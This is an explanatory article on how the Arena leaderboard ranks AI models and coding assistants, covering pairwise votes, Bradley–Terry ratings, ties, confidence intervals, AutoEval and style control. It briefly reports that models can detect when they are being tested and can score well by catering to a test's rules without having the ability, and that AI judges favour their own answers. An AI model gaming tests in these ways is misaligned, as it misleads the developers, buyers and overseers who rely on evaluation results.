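# Ranking AI models and coding assistants by crowdsourced pairwise human preference

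## What a pairwise preference arena is

A pairwise preference arena is a website that ranks AI models by asking people to compare their answers. A visitor types a request, two models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer without knowing which models wrote them. The platform turns thousands or millions of these votes into a public ranking, or leaderboard. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the best-known of these platforms in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. It began with chatbots and now also ranks image and video generators and coding assistants, which complete, write or edit code for a user. Arena says it coined the term "arena" for a place where users judge competing models, and other companies have since adopted it.

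### One battle, from prompt to vote

Arena calls a comparison of two anonymous answers to the same prompt a "battle". Suppose a visitor asks for a short script that renames a folder of photographs by date. The platform picks two models, sends the request to both and shows their replies side by side as A and B. One script might be ten lines long with a sentence of explanation, and the other forty lines long with comments, headings and a list of possible problems. The visitor reads both, may or may not run them, and presses one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, "tie" or "both are bad". A vote for A or B is a decisive vote because it picks a winner.

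Visitors write their own prompts. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues left the prompt box empty to collect requests as varied as the ones people make in real use, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the research paper that set out the method. A visitor who cannot decide may keep chatting, and the same two models answer each follow-up until the visitor votes, according to Arena's help page *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (November 2026). Conversations in the January 2024 data averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes rested on a single request and one pair of replies.

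The models' names appear once the visitor votes. The platform then draws two new models, even if the visitor stays in the same chat. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the names are hidden count toward the ranking. The site also has a Side by Side mode, where visitors choose two named models and vote between them, and a Direct mode, where they talk to one model without voting. Arena collects data from both modes for research but excludes it from the ranking.

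Hidden names are meant to keep reputation from influencing votes. Otherwise, someone who already believes that one company makes the best models could vote for the company. A reply that names its maker would defeat this purpose, so Chiang and colleagues used a keyword search to discard conversations containing the name of a model or developer. Unreleased models appear under codenames. Arena later disclosed, for example, that Google's image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image had appeared on the site as "Nano-Banana" before its release. A regular visitor may still come to recognize a model by how it writes.

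The organizers have changed how they choose which models to pair. In the first week they favored pairings they expected to be strong, then switched to giving every pair the same chance to cover the whole field. By early 2024 they were favoring pairs of models with similar strength, where the outcome is least certain and each extra vote is most informative. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model converts all the wins and losses into a rating for each AI model, which determines its rank.

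### Why people compare answers and do not score them

Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise comparison over scoring single answers because it is hard to get a large crowd of strangers to follow the same grading rubric. If people marked each answer out of ten, one person might give a six where another would give an eight, and a model's average mark would depend partly on who happened to grade it. In a battle, the same person judges both answers to the same request, so their strictness applies to both and largely doesn't affect which one they prefer.

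Pairwise comparison also suits a field that keeps growing. In *Chatbot Arena*, the blog post that launched the site, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) wanted a system that could place a new model after relatively few trials and produce a single order even without enough data on every possible pair. The last requirement matters more now than it did then, because nine models make only 36 pairs, while the 427 models on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026 make 90,951.

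The drawback is that a vote doesn't measure absolute quality. A model wins a battle when a voter prefers its answer to one particular opponent's, whether both answers are excellent or both are useless. "Both are bad" is the only button that records whether the answers were any good. NVIDIA, the chip company, has an arena tool that lets annotators choose among five grades, from strongly preferring A to strongly preferring B, but these grades still only compare the two outputs. Annotators can also mark both outputs as bad or skip the match.

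### Why fixed tests seemed insufficient

When Chatbot Arena appeared, the usual way to evaluate a language model was a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that a program could mark against an answer key. Chiang and colleagues grant that such tests are cheap and that anyone can repeat them, but object that the questions are not open-ended, that they can leak into later models' training data, and that many complex tasks have no definitive right answer. Zheng and colleagues had made much the same point a year earlier, writing that it is hard for a program to judge the quality of an open-ended reply.

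When announcing a new round of funding in October 2026, Arena also argued that fixed benchmarks stop working once a model can detect that it is being tested. *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, quotes the announcement and adds that AI labs had found their models could score highly by catering to a test's rules without having the corresponding ability.

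These objections call for different remedies. Leaked questions can be replaced with fresh ones, which can still have an answer key. Chiang and colleagues mention Codeforces, a site that holds regular programming contests, as a source of new problems. Only the lack of a right answer is a reason to ask people for their preferences. It is a good reason for a wedding toast or advice on a difficult letter, but a weaker one for code, since a programmer can often run a program and see whether it does the job. NVIDIA's documentation for its own arena tool likewise advises developers to use something else when they have a correct answer and a metric to measure it.

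### From a Berkeley project to a company

LMSYS, a research group with members at Berkeley, Stanford and the University of California, San Diego, produced the first ranking from votes cast between April 24 and May 1, 2023. It used about 4,700 votes on nine openly available models. Vicuna-13b, which LMSYS had built, ranked first. By January 2024, the cutoff for the data in the research paper, the site had around 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on more than 50 models, including models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. About 77% of the conversations were in English.

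The project got its own website in September 2024. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) gave independence and long-term growth as the reasons. The project became a business in April 2025 with the founding of Arena Intelligence Inc., when it had about one million visitors a month, according to McKay's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. On January 28, 2026, the company dropped "LM", short for language model, from its name because the site by then ranked much more than language models. It now earns its revenue by selling evaluations, including to developers whose models it ranks. Investors valued it at $1.7 billion in January 2026 and at $3.1 billion in October.

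Arena's size depends on what is counted. In *$100M in eight months*, a June 2026 post, the company's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), published the same week, gave the number of side-by-side evaluations as more than 10 million. The text leaderboard, which journalists usually mean by "the" Arena ranking, had 9,241,799 votes on November 22, 2026 (Arena, 2026). Angelopoulos did not break down the larger total, but much of the difference presumably comes from votes on images, video and web apps, which have their own leaderboards, and from votes that do not count toward any ranking. The vote count for a particular leaderboard is the relevant figure for judging how solid its ranks are.

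There have been other platforms like Arena. Design Arena uses pairwise votes to rank models, app-building products and autonomous coding agents on work such as websites and games, according to Sacra's *Design Arena*. Yupp, founded in 2024, let the public try many models for free and sold evaluations to AI labs. It attracted more than 1.3 million users and some paying labs but never found a strong enough market, and it announced its closure on March 31, 2026, according to IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026).

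### Who uses the rankings

Developers use Arena before a launch as well as after it. They can enter several unreleased variants of a model under codenames, see how the public votes, and decide which one to release. Arena (2025) counted more than 300 such pre-release evaluations by April 2025. If the released model meets Arena's rules, Arena publishes its score on the public leaderboard under the model's real name, in time for the launch publicity.

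Companies that buy AI must choose among many models, but vendors' claims are of limited help and testing every model in-house is slow and expensive. The Next Web (2026) considered this the main reason investors had become interested in a neutral ranking. Arena's list also circulates well beyond its own site. The Japanese bank MUFG's note *AI Weekly 4 10 Updated Rankings on Global AI Language Models* (2026) reproduced the top forty and showed the current top ten beside those of earlier years. The press uses the list as a league table, and Sherwood News' *AI leaderboard maker LMArena hits $1.7 billion valuation* recommended it to anyone who wants to know "who's up and who's down" among AI models.

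People even bet directly on arena rankings. Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of June* shows a betting market with 7,380 traders and a volume of $5 million. Under its rules, the "best AI model" was the one ranked first on Arena's text leaderboard at noon, New York time, on June 30, 2026, with style control off. Style control is Arena's adjustment for features such as the length and formatting of an answer. With it on, a different company could in principle have won on the same votes.

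### What a rank measures, and why it moves

All these users treat a rank as a fact about a model's quality, but for coding assistants it is unclear what the rank measures. By November 22, 2026, prompts about software and IT accounted for 3,086,586 votes on Arena's text leaderboard, a third of the total (Arena, 2026). Yet voters do not have to run the code before choosing. The visitor with the photographs may have preferred the forty-line script because it looked thorough, and it may fail on the first file. The Next Web described the ranking as a measure of which answer people prefer, not which is correct. How closely preference matches correctness for code is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a snippet in a chat window, a web page that the voter can click through, and an agent that works on a task in many steps.

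A model can lose several places in a month even if neither the model nor anyone's opinion of it has changed, because ratings near the top are close together and new competitors arrive constantly. On the text leaderboard of November 22, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a rating of 1,527, seven points above the next model. On Arena's scale, a lead of that size means winning about 51 of every 100 decisive votes. The models in fifth to tenth place were all within six points of one another. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records additions to one or more leaderboards on each of October 22, 23 and 24.

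A rise in a model's rank is even harder to explain, because Arena uses votes to produce the ranking and also shares some of them with developers to help them build better models, according to its *How It Works*. A higher rank after an update could mean that the new version writes better code, that the developer has trained it to suit the tastes of Arena's voters, or that Arena has changed which votes it counts and how it weighs them.

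## How votes become ratings

Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for ranking competitors who meet in pairs. It assumes that the gap between two AI models' ratings determines how often one beats the other. Arena then computes the ratings that best fit all the votes.

### From a rating gap to a chance of winning

Call the ratings of two models a and b. Leaving ties aside for now, the chance that model A beats model B is

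P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400))

If the ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and A's chance of winning is one half. If A leads by 400 points, the power of ten is 0.1 and the chance is 1/1.1, or about 91%, which is ten wins for every loss. A small lead puts the chance only slightly above one half.

| A's lead in points | A's expected wins in 100 battles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 |
| 5 | 50.7 |
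| 10 | 51.4 |
| 50 | 57.1 |
| 100 | 64.0 |
| 200 | 76.0 |
| 400 | 90.9 |

Statisticians usually write the same curve with the constant e in place of 10 and convert the results afterwards. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) multiplies each fitted strength by 400/ln 10, about 173.7, and adds 1,500. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil) gives the rule as "multiply by 400 and add 1,000", which produces the table above only if the fit used powers of ten.

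The added constant is arbitrary because adding 500 points to every model's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. A rating of 1,527 therefore has meaning only relative to the other ratings on the same leaderboard. For the same reason, a model rated 1,550 for code and 1,500 for general text is not necessarily better at code than at general text.

To find the ratings, the computer starts with a trial set and uses the formula to work out how probable each actual vote was. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the likelihood, the probability of the whole record of votes under the trial ratings. The computer then adjusts the ratings until the likelihood is as high as it can go. A product of a million numbers below one is too small for a computer to store, so in practice the program adds up logarithms:

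log-likelihood = sum over all battles of log P(the winner beats the loser)

Clayton points out in *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations* that fitting a Bradley–Terry model is the same calculation as logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each battle becomes a row of data with a 1 for one model, a −1 for the other and zeros for the rest, and the regression's coefficients are the ratings. Arena can add further columns to account for such things as an answer's style, and it gives this flexibility as one reason for choosing Bradley–Terry.

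### A worked example with three models

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 battles, B beats C in 60 of 100, and A beats C in 80 of 100. B loses to A as often as it beats C, so its fitted rating must be exactly halfway between theirs, which leaves only the size of the gap to calculate.

The likelihood is highest when each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A won 60 + 80 = 140 battles. A gap of 100 points predicts 64 wins over B, and a gap of 200 points predicts 76 wins over C, for a total of 140. The fitted ratings are therefore about 100 points apart, for example 1,100, 1,000 and 900.

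| Pair | Observed wins in 100 | Predicted wins in 100 | Gap that would match this pair alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60 | 64 | 70 points |
| B over C | 60 | 64 | 70 points |
| A over C | 80 | 76 | 241 points |

The fitted ratings reproduce each model's total wins but not the result of any single pair. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, odds multiply along a chain. A won 60 of 100 votes against B, and B won 60 of 100 against C, so each had odds of 1.5 to 1. A's odds against C should then be 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, which is 69 wins in 100. The voters gave A 80 wins, which is 4 to 1. No choice of the two rating gaps can match all three observed shares, so the fit overstates the winner's share in the two close contests and understates it in the lopsided one. Gaps of 70 points would match the first two pairs, but they would make the full record only about a sixth as probable as the fitted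 gaps do.

With 100 battles per pair, a miss of four wins could easily be luck. If the win shares stayed the same over 10,000 battles per pair, the miss would be too large to be luck, but the fitted ratings would be exactly the same. More votes make the compromise between pairs more precise without making it match the result for each pair.

The example also shows that a model's rating depends on the other models in the ranking. Without C, A's lead over B would be 70 points. Adding C raises it to 100, although no vote between A and B has changed. The voters in this example still agree on an order. The formula would fit much worse if A beat B, B beat C and C beat A.

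### One vote at a time or all votes at once

Chatbot Arena's first leaderboards used Elo, the rating system familiar from chess. Elo predicts results with the same curve but changes the two ratings after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw. The constant K, which the organizers choose, sets how far one result can move a rating. If K is 32 and two models are both rated 1,000, the winner rises to 1,016 and the loser drops to 984.

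If the loser wins the rematch, it gains a little more than 16 points because it was the slight underdog. It finishes at about 1,001.5 and its opponent at about 998.5. The two models have one win each, but the one that won last is ahead. A Bradley–Terry fit to both battles at once would rate them equal.

Elo gives recent games more influence, which makes sense for chess players because they improve and decline. A frozen model doesn't change, and Clayton gives this as the reason Elo suits AI models poorly. A score updated after every vote never converges, which Angelopoulos and colleagues describe as both the benefit and the drawback of the method. The score can track changes in skill, but it keeps fluctuating even when skill stays the same. In December 2023, Chatbot Arena switched to fitting all the votes together with the Bradley–Terry model, and Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explained that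 the resulting ratings are better for statistical estimation. News reports in 2026 still call Arena's ratings "Elo scores".

Switching from Elo to a fit over all the votes has a drawback when a model changes over time. A company can change a hosted model's hidden instructions, or store its parameters at lower precision to save money, without renaming the model. An Elo rating would drift toward the new version's level, but a fit to all the votes gives the old and new versions one blended rating.

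### Votes that name no winner

The basic formula does not account for draws. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that draws made up 30–40% of votes in three public sets of Arena battles. Arena has usually counted each draw as half a win and half a loss for each model.

The older leaderboard code, which Clayton rewrote, treats "both are bad" the same as "tie". Every vote starts with the value 0.5, and the program replaces it with 1 or 0 only if the voter chose A or B. Two scripts that both crash therefore count as evidence that the models that wrote them are equally strong, just as two scripts that both work perfectly do.

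Arena has since replaced that code with a package described in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*. Arena says the package runs all of the site's leaderboards and that its improvements include reweighting, faster confidence intervals and a general speedup. The package implements the Bradley–Terry model and an extension for features such as style, but it does not model ties separately. In 2026, Kargi and Salinas still called the half-and-half split the Chatbot Arena convention.

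Counting each tie as half a win for both models pulls their ratings closer together. Suppose A wins 60 votes against B and loses 40, and in another 50 the voter picks neither. The fit treats this as 85 wins to 65, which reduces A's lead from 70 rating points to 47. A is credited with 57% of the wins, although it won 60% of the votes in which someone picked a winner. When many votes are ties, a rating gap therefore understates how often the stronger model wins among people who pick a winner.

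A draw is doubtful evidence that two models are equal. Tang and colleagues replayed the battles in order and predicted each result from the ratings so far. They tested four rating systems, each with and without rating updates after draws. Ignoring draws improved prediction accuracy by 0.5% to 3% on average (1.1% for Bradley–Terry), even though the test still included draws. Dropping the same number of votes at random did not help, so the improvement did not come simply from using less data.

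In the same study, Tang and colleagues offer an explanation based on 3,000 prompts that GPT-4.1 graded for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while the closeness of the two models' ratings made almost no difference. If someone asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will both say Paris. A short coding question with one obvious answer may also produce a tie. Such ties reflect the question more than the models' relative ability.

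Some statistical models give ties their own probability. In the Rao–Kupper model of 1967, a voter declares a tie whenever the difference between the two answers falls below a threshold. If that threshold is about 120 points, two equally rated models would each win a third of their battles and tie the remaining third. At a gap of 200 points, the stronger model would win 61%, lose 14% and tie 25%. The Davidson model of 1970 uses a different formula, but it also makes ties most likely between equally rated models.

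In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested both models on Chatbot Arena data and found errors above 10% in the predicted ties. Both models use a single threshold for every pair, and they concluded that one was not enough. A separate threshold for each of the tens of thousands of possible pairs would be far too many, so they gave each chatbot a small set of numbers describing its tendency to tie. Adding the two chatbots' contributions gives the threshold for that pair.

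This "factored" tie model cut the error in fitting ties by two orders of magnitude and improved the fit to wins and losses by a similar amount. However, fitting ties better need not change which AI model ranks first. The tie model also leaves out the prompt, which Tang and colleagues found predicts ties better than the closeness of the AI models' ratings does.

In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its direct chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. On May 12 it started counting those votes in the ranking, an exception to its practice of excluding direct chats. Arena says it discards the vote if the visitor presses "skip", so these votes include no ties. These conversations also contain longer and harder prompts and more coding, and Arena added two terms to the fit to correct for biases it had noticed in them.

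### Which models meet, and how much each vote counts

The sampling rule in the 2024 research paper drew each pair in proportion to how much one more vote on it would reduce the uncertainty. That reduction shrinks quickly as votes accumulate. If two pairs had equally variable results, the rule would draw a pair with 100 votes about 31 times as often as one with 1,000.

Arena now uses a simpler policy to choose models for battles, described in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (last updated April 30, 2026). Each public model typically has the same chance of appearing, but Arena may show new and leading models more often. Every battle includes at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles are between public models only. The rest can include unreleased models that developers are testing. A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before it joins the leaderboard.

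Uneven sampling can distort the ratings. In the three-model example, suppose A and C are compared 1,000 times instead of 100, and A still wins 80%. That pair now dominates the fit, and A's lead over B grows from 100 points to about 117, although no pair's win rate has changed. To prevent this, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues divide the weight of each vote by the probability of drawing that pair. Votes from common pairings then count for less than votes from rare ones, and the lead returns to 100 points.

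This correction is useful because the Bradley–Terry formula is only approximately right. If it described voters perfectly, any mix of pairs would lead to the same ratings apart from chance. Arena says that its scores remain unbiased however it sets the sampling probabilities. That is true in the sense that the weighted fit estimates the ratings that an even mix of all pairs would produce. But weighting can't make up for missing votes, and a few heavily weighted votes make a rating noisier.

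Researchers at the University of Michigan, concerned about uneven vote counts, compared Elo, Bradley–Terry, Glicko and a method based on Markov chains, the mathematics that Google uses to rank web pages. Glicko is similar to Elo but also tracks how uncertain each rating is, and changes uncertain ratings more. The researchers fitted each system to part of two crowdsourced datasets, one of them from Chatbot Arena, and checked its rankings against the win rates in the rest. They also tested how much the results changed with the system's settings, and whether a model that beat another always ranked above it.

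Glicko gave the most consistent results, especially when some models had more comparisons than others, according to Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips*. Elo and the Markov chain method depended heavily on their settings. Bradley–Terry has no such settings, which the researchers considered an advantage for large datasets, but it was accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons. Otherwise, a new model with a few early wins could look stronger than it was.

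The evidence for Glicko is mixed. Tang and colleagues tested Glicko-2, a later version, and found that it predicted battles about as well as Bradley–Terry, while Elo was a median of 3.6 percentage points behind. They used a Bradley–Terry variant that updates after each vote, so neither study shows how well Arena's current weighted fit rates new models. The margin of error beside a rating is a more direct protection against a lucky start.

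### Reading a rank from overlapping intervals

Arena publishes a confidence interval for each rating. If it repeatedly collected the same number of votes and recalculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the rating that unlimited votes would give.

The early leaderboards estimated confidence intervals by bootstrapping. The program drew a new set of votes at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and refitted the ratings. It did this 100 times to measure how much the ratings varied. With 1.7 million votes and 138 models, this took 19 minutes before Clayton reduced it to 8 seconds. Arena-Rank now calculates the intervals directly from a formula. In LMArena's published sample output, based on votes released in July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 1,124.1 and a variance of 10.85. The square root of the variance is 3.29, and 1.96 times that is 6.5, so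 the interval runs from 1,117.6 to 1,130.5.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues calculated the intervals with a type of formula called a "sandwich" estimator, which remains valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong. The intervals measure uncertainty in the best-compromise ratings, not how well those ratings predict each matchup. In the three-model example, the interval around A's 100-point lead would narrow steadily as votes came in, even though A kept beating B in 60% of battles rather than the predicted 64%. The interval also doesn't account for how a different crowd might have voted.

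To turn intervals into ranks, the research paper counted how many models were clearly above a given model, meaning that their whole interval was higher than its own, and added one. Several models could share first place under this rule. On November 14, 2025, Arena began giving every model a unique rank based on its rating alone, and publishing a "rank spread" beside it. Arena defines the two ends of the spread as follows:

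- Best possible rank: 1 plus the number of models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit.
- Worst possible rank: 1 plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit.

The text leaderboard for August 31 to September 6, 2026, which appeared in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), shows how wide these spreads can be. The last column applies Arena's rule to only the top ten models, so a model's true worst rank may be lower than shown.

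| Rank | Model | Rating | Votes | Possible ranks among these ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 1,507 ± 5 | 27,189 | 1–6 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1,505 ± 4 | 72,099 | 1–6 |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1,504 ± 11 | 2,906 | 1–10 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1,502 ± 4 | 60,103 | 1–7 |
| 5 | Muse Spark 1.2 (xHigh) | 1,499 ± 10 | 3,240 | 1–10 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,498 ± 3 | 76,015 | 2–10 |
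| 7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,494 ± 4 | 61,238 | 3–10 |
| 8 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (High) | 1,494 ± 9 | 5,125 | 1–10 |
| 9 | Claude Opus 5 (High) | 1,493 ± 5 | 35,174 | 3–10 |
| 10 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 1,492 ± 5 | 24,064 | 4–10 |

Six of the ten models could have been first. Claude Fable 5.1 entered the table that week in third place, but it had fewer than 3,000 votes. Its interval ran from 1,493 to 1,515, so its true rank could have been anywhere from first to tenth or lower. Claude Fable 5 had about nine times as many votes and a margin less than half as wide. The order has since changed. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* record the arrival of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on November 19, and three days later Gemini 4 Carbon was leading.

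Arena cautiously calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. Gemini 3.8 Flash had an upper limit of 1,503, just above Claude Fable 5's lower limit of 1,502, so their intervals overlap and they count as tied. But Gemini would be ahead only if its true rating were near the top of its interval and Claude's were near the bottom. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the difference is √(5² + 9²), or about 10 points, which is less than the 13 points between their ratings, so a direct comparison would put Claude Fable 5 ahead.

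The spreads may be too narrow in another respect. The original paper built its intervals jointly, so that with high probability no model on the board would get a worse rank than it deserved. The sample output from Arena-Rank shows a separate 95% interval for each model. On a board of 427 models, about 21 such intervals would miss the model's true rating. Huang and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the top model.

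### Predicting votes before they arrive

A new model gets the most attention on its release day, when it may have no public votes. On July 30, 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which estimates a rating from predicted votes. Arena labels the estimate "AutoEval" on the leaderboard and replaces it once enough people have voted.

The predictions come from a reward model, an AI system that scores answers to prompts. Arena trained it on millions of past votes to give higher scores to the answers people preferred. To rate a new model, AutoEval has it answer real prompts from recent battles. The reward model scores each new answer and an answer another model gave to the same prompt, and a formula turns the difference between the scores into a probability, such as a 70% chance that voters would prefer the new model's answer. AutoEval enters these probabilities as fractional votes in the usual calculation,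 alongside the human votes for all the other models. The process takes less than an hour.

Arena tested AutoEval by training a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and using it to rate models released later. The predicted order matched the order from human votes with a rank correlation above 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match. Many models on a leaderboard are far apart and easy to put in order, which makes a high correlation easier to reach, so Arena's results for pairs of models are more informative. AutoEval picked the better model more than 90% of the time when the true gap was over 10 points, and every time when it was over 15.

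This is accurate enough for a developer who wants to discard the weaker half of a dozen candidates, but it would not have settled the order of the September table, where only 15 points separated first place from tenth. Arena also acknowledges that people's preferences change over time, so a reward model trained on old votes gradually becomes outdated. Arena considers code particularly difficult because a good judgment has to account for correctness, technical quality and the look of the finished product. A reward model trained on votes can at best learn what voters choose, including any tendency to choose code that looks thorough but doesn't work.

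A cheaper alternative is to have an ordinary chatbot judge the answers. Arena found its text reward model 8–10% more accurate at predicting human preferences than leading chatbots, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On September 30, 2026, Arena also reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do.

Favoritism may not be the whole explanation. A judge that got a hard question wrong is likely to misjudge other answers to it as well, whoever wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tested this by comparing how often a judge voted for its own wrong answer with how often it voted for another model's wrong answer. Across 37,448 queries, only 51% of the apparent cases of self-preference remained statistically significant, so about half of the earlier findings could reflect judges that couldn't answer the question themselves. Either problem distorts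 a leaderboard's ranking, but keeping a judge away from its own answers would not help it with questions it can't answer.

The choice of judge can greatly change a model's score and rank. Kargi and Salinas cite Arena-Hard, an automated test in which a chatbot compares answers, where changing the judge lowered Gemini 2.5's win rate from 79% to 49% and moved it from second place to eighth. They then tested whether AI judges could reproduce human ratings as well as human rankings. Eight judges each compared about 25,000 pairs of answers from a public set of Arena battles involving 55 models. Most put the models in nearly the same order as the human votes, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.98, but their ratings were off by an average of 27.5 to 63.4 points, depending on the judge.

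The judges rated strong models too high and weak models too low. Kargi and Salinas traced this mainly to recording every judgment as a plain win, loss or tie. Scores of 9 and 8 indicate a much closer contest than scores of 8 and 2, but both are recorded as one win. They replaced the plain results with probabilities, so that a narrow victory might count as 0.55 of a win and a clear one as 0.95, and set the conversion to match human votes. AutoEval's fractional votes work on the same principle.

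With this change, the average error across the 55 models fell substantially, to 17.9 points, without any human votes on the model under test. An error of that size would be small enough to tell a strong model from a mediocre one, but it still exceeds the gap between first and tenth place in the September table.

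## Correcting ratings for style, position and factual errors

A visitor may prefer a forty-line renaming script because its code is better or only because it looks thorough. The basic Bradley–Terry fit gives the model the same credit either way. Since August 2024, Arena has tried to separate these reasons by adding terms to the fit for the length and formatting of answers. In 2026, it added corrections for the side of the screen on which an answer appears, the company behind earlier answers, and factual errors. Any of these corrections can change the models' order without new votes.

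### How style control works

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control to explain why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude models lower than many users expected. It counts four features of each answer: its length in tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and its headers, bold passages and lists. For each battle, the fit becomes

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ₁ × length difference + γ₂ × header difference + γ₃ × bold difference + γ₄ × list difference

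The log-odds are the natural logarithm of A's odds of winning, and multiplying them by about 173.7 converts them to rating points. Each style coefficient γ measures how far a feature shifts the odds. The computer estimates the coefficients and the models' strengths together from the same votes.

Twenty extra tokens are hardly noticeable in a long answer but can double a short one. LMSYS therefore divides each difference by the total for the two answers:

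difference = (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, and answers of 40 and 20 tokens by 0.33. LMSYS then rescales the features to make their coefficients comparable.

| Features in the fit | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
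| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

With all four features in the fit, one extra unit of length adds about 43 rating points, enough to raise a 50% chance of winning to 56%. One extra unit of bold text adds about 3 points. Each style coefficient depends on which other features are in the fit. For example, leaving length out more than triples the coefficient for lists, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

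A 100-point lead in the corrected ratings still predicts 64 wins in 100, but only when the two answers don't differ on the four style features. *RSI Arena* (2026) explains this for its own ratings, which follow Arena's method. According to the same paper, Arena's leaderboard has shown style-controlled ratings by default since May 2025.

In 2026 Arena released its past leaderboards as a dataset. The text, vision, search and document rankings each come with and without style control. The web development ranking has only one version, so readers can't check how much style control would change its order.

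### How a lead can disappear

Suppose models A and B meet in 1,000 battles, and A usually writes the longer answer. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the longer answer is always longer by the same proportion and that the formatting never differs.

| | Battles | A wins | B wins | A's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer is longer | 840 | 480 | 360 | 4 to 3 |
| B's answer is longer | 160 | 40 | 120 | 1 to 3 |
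| All battles | 1,000 | 520 | 480 | 13 to 12 |

The basic fit uses only the totals and puts A 14 points ahead of B. Style control estimates A's odds of winning at equal length and how much a longer answer multiplies a model's odds. Equal-length odds of 2 to 3 and a multiplier of 2 match both rows exactly, because A's odds are 2/3 × 2 = 4/3 when its answer is longer and 2/3 ÷ 2 = 1/3 when B's is. At equal length, A would win only 40 battles in 100, which puts it 70 points behind B.

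This result depends on the 160 battles in which B wrote more. If A had written the longer answer every time, it would have been impossible to tell from votes between these two models whether A won because of ability or length. A real leaderboard also uses battles among hundreds of other models to estimate the length coefficient, which assumes that length sways voters equally whichever models they are comparing.

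### Which models moved in 2024

Five models shared sixth place on the uncorrected leaderboard when LMSYS introduced style control, and the correction spread them out between fourth and eighteenth.

| Model | Uncorrected | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
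| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus gained two places from the length correction alone but eight from the formatting correction alone. This suggests that its plain formatting had hurt its rank more than its short answers had, even though length has by far the largest coefficient. A correction's effect on a model's rank depends on both the size of the coefficient and how unusual the model's style is. On a separate ranking for hard prompts, GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to tie for first.

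The effect of style did not fade as users gained experience with chatbots, at least in the short run. Arena (2025) found the style coefficients fairly stable in votes from April to July 2025.

### Tone and emoji

By April 2025 newer models seemed more emotionally expressive, and the platform tested whether voters favored them for it. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, sorted the chatbots' replies into five tones from "very negative" to "very positive". One "very positive" sample reply calls a question about an actor's dog delightful and includes six emoji.

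LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* gives coefficients of 0.029 for a very positive tone, 0.015 for a positive one, −0.026 for a neutral one and −0.043 for a negative one. In the same fit, the coefficient for length was 0.238. Emoji had almost no effect of their own (−0.004). Adding tone and emoji to the existing correction lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7, which is more subdued.

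The effect looks larger in the raw win rates, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. But these rates don't adjust for which model wrote the answer or how long it was. If newer models are both more capable and more cheerful, some of those wins come from ability rather than tone.

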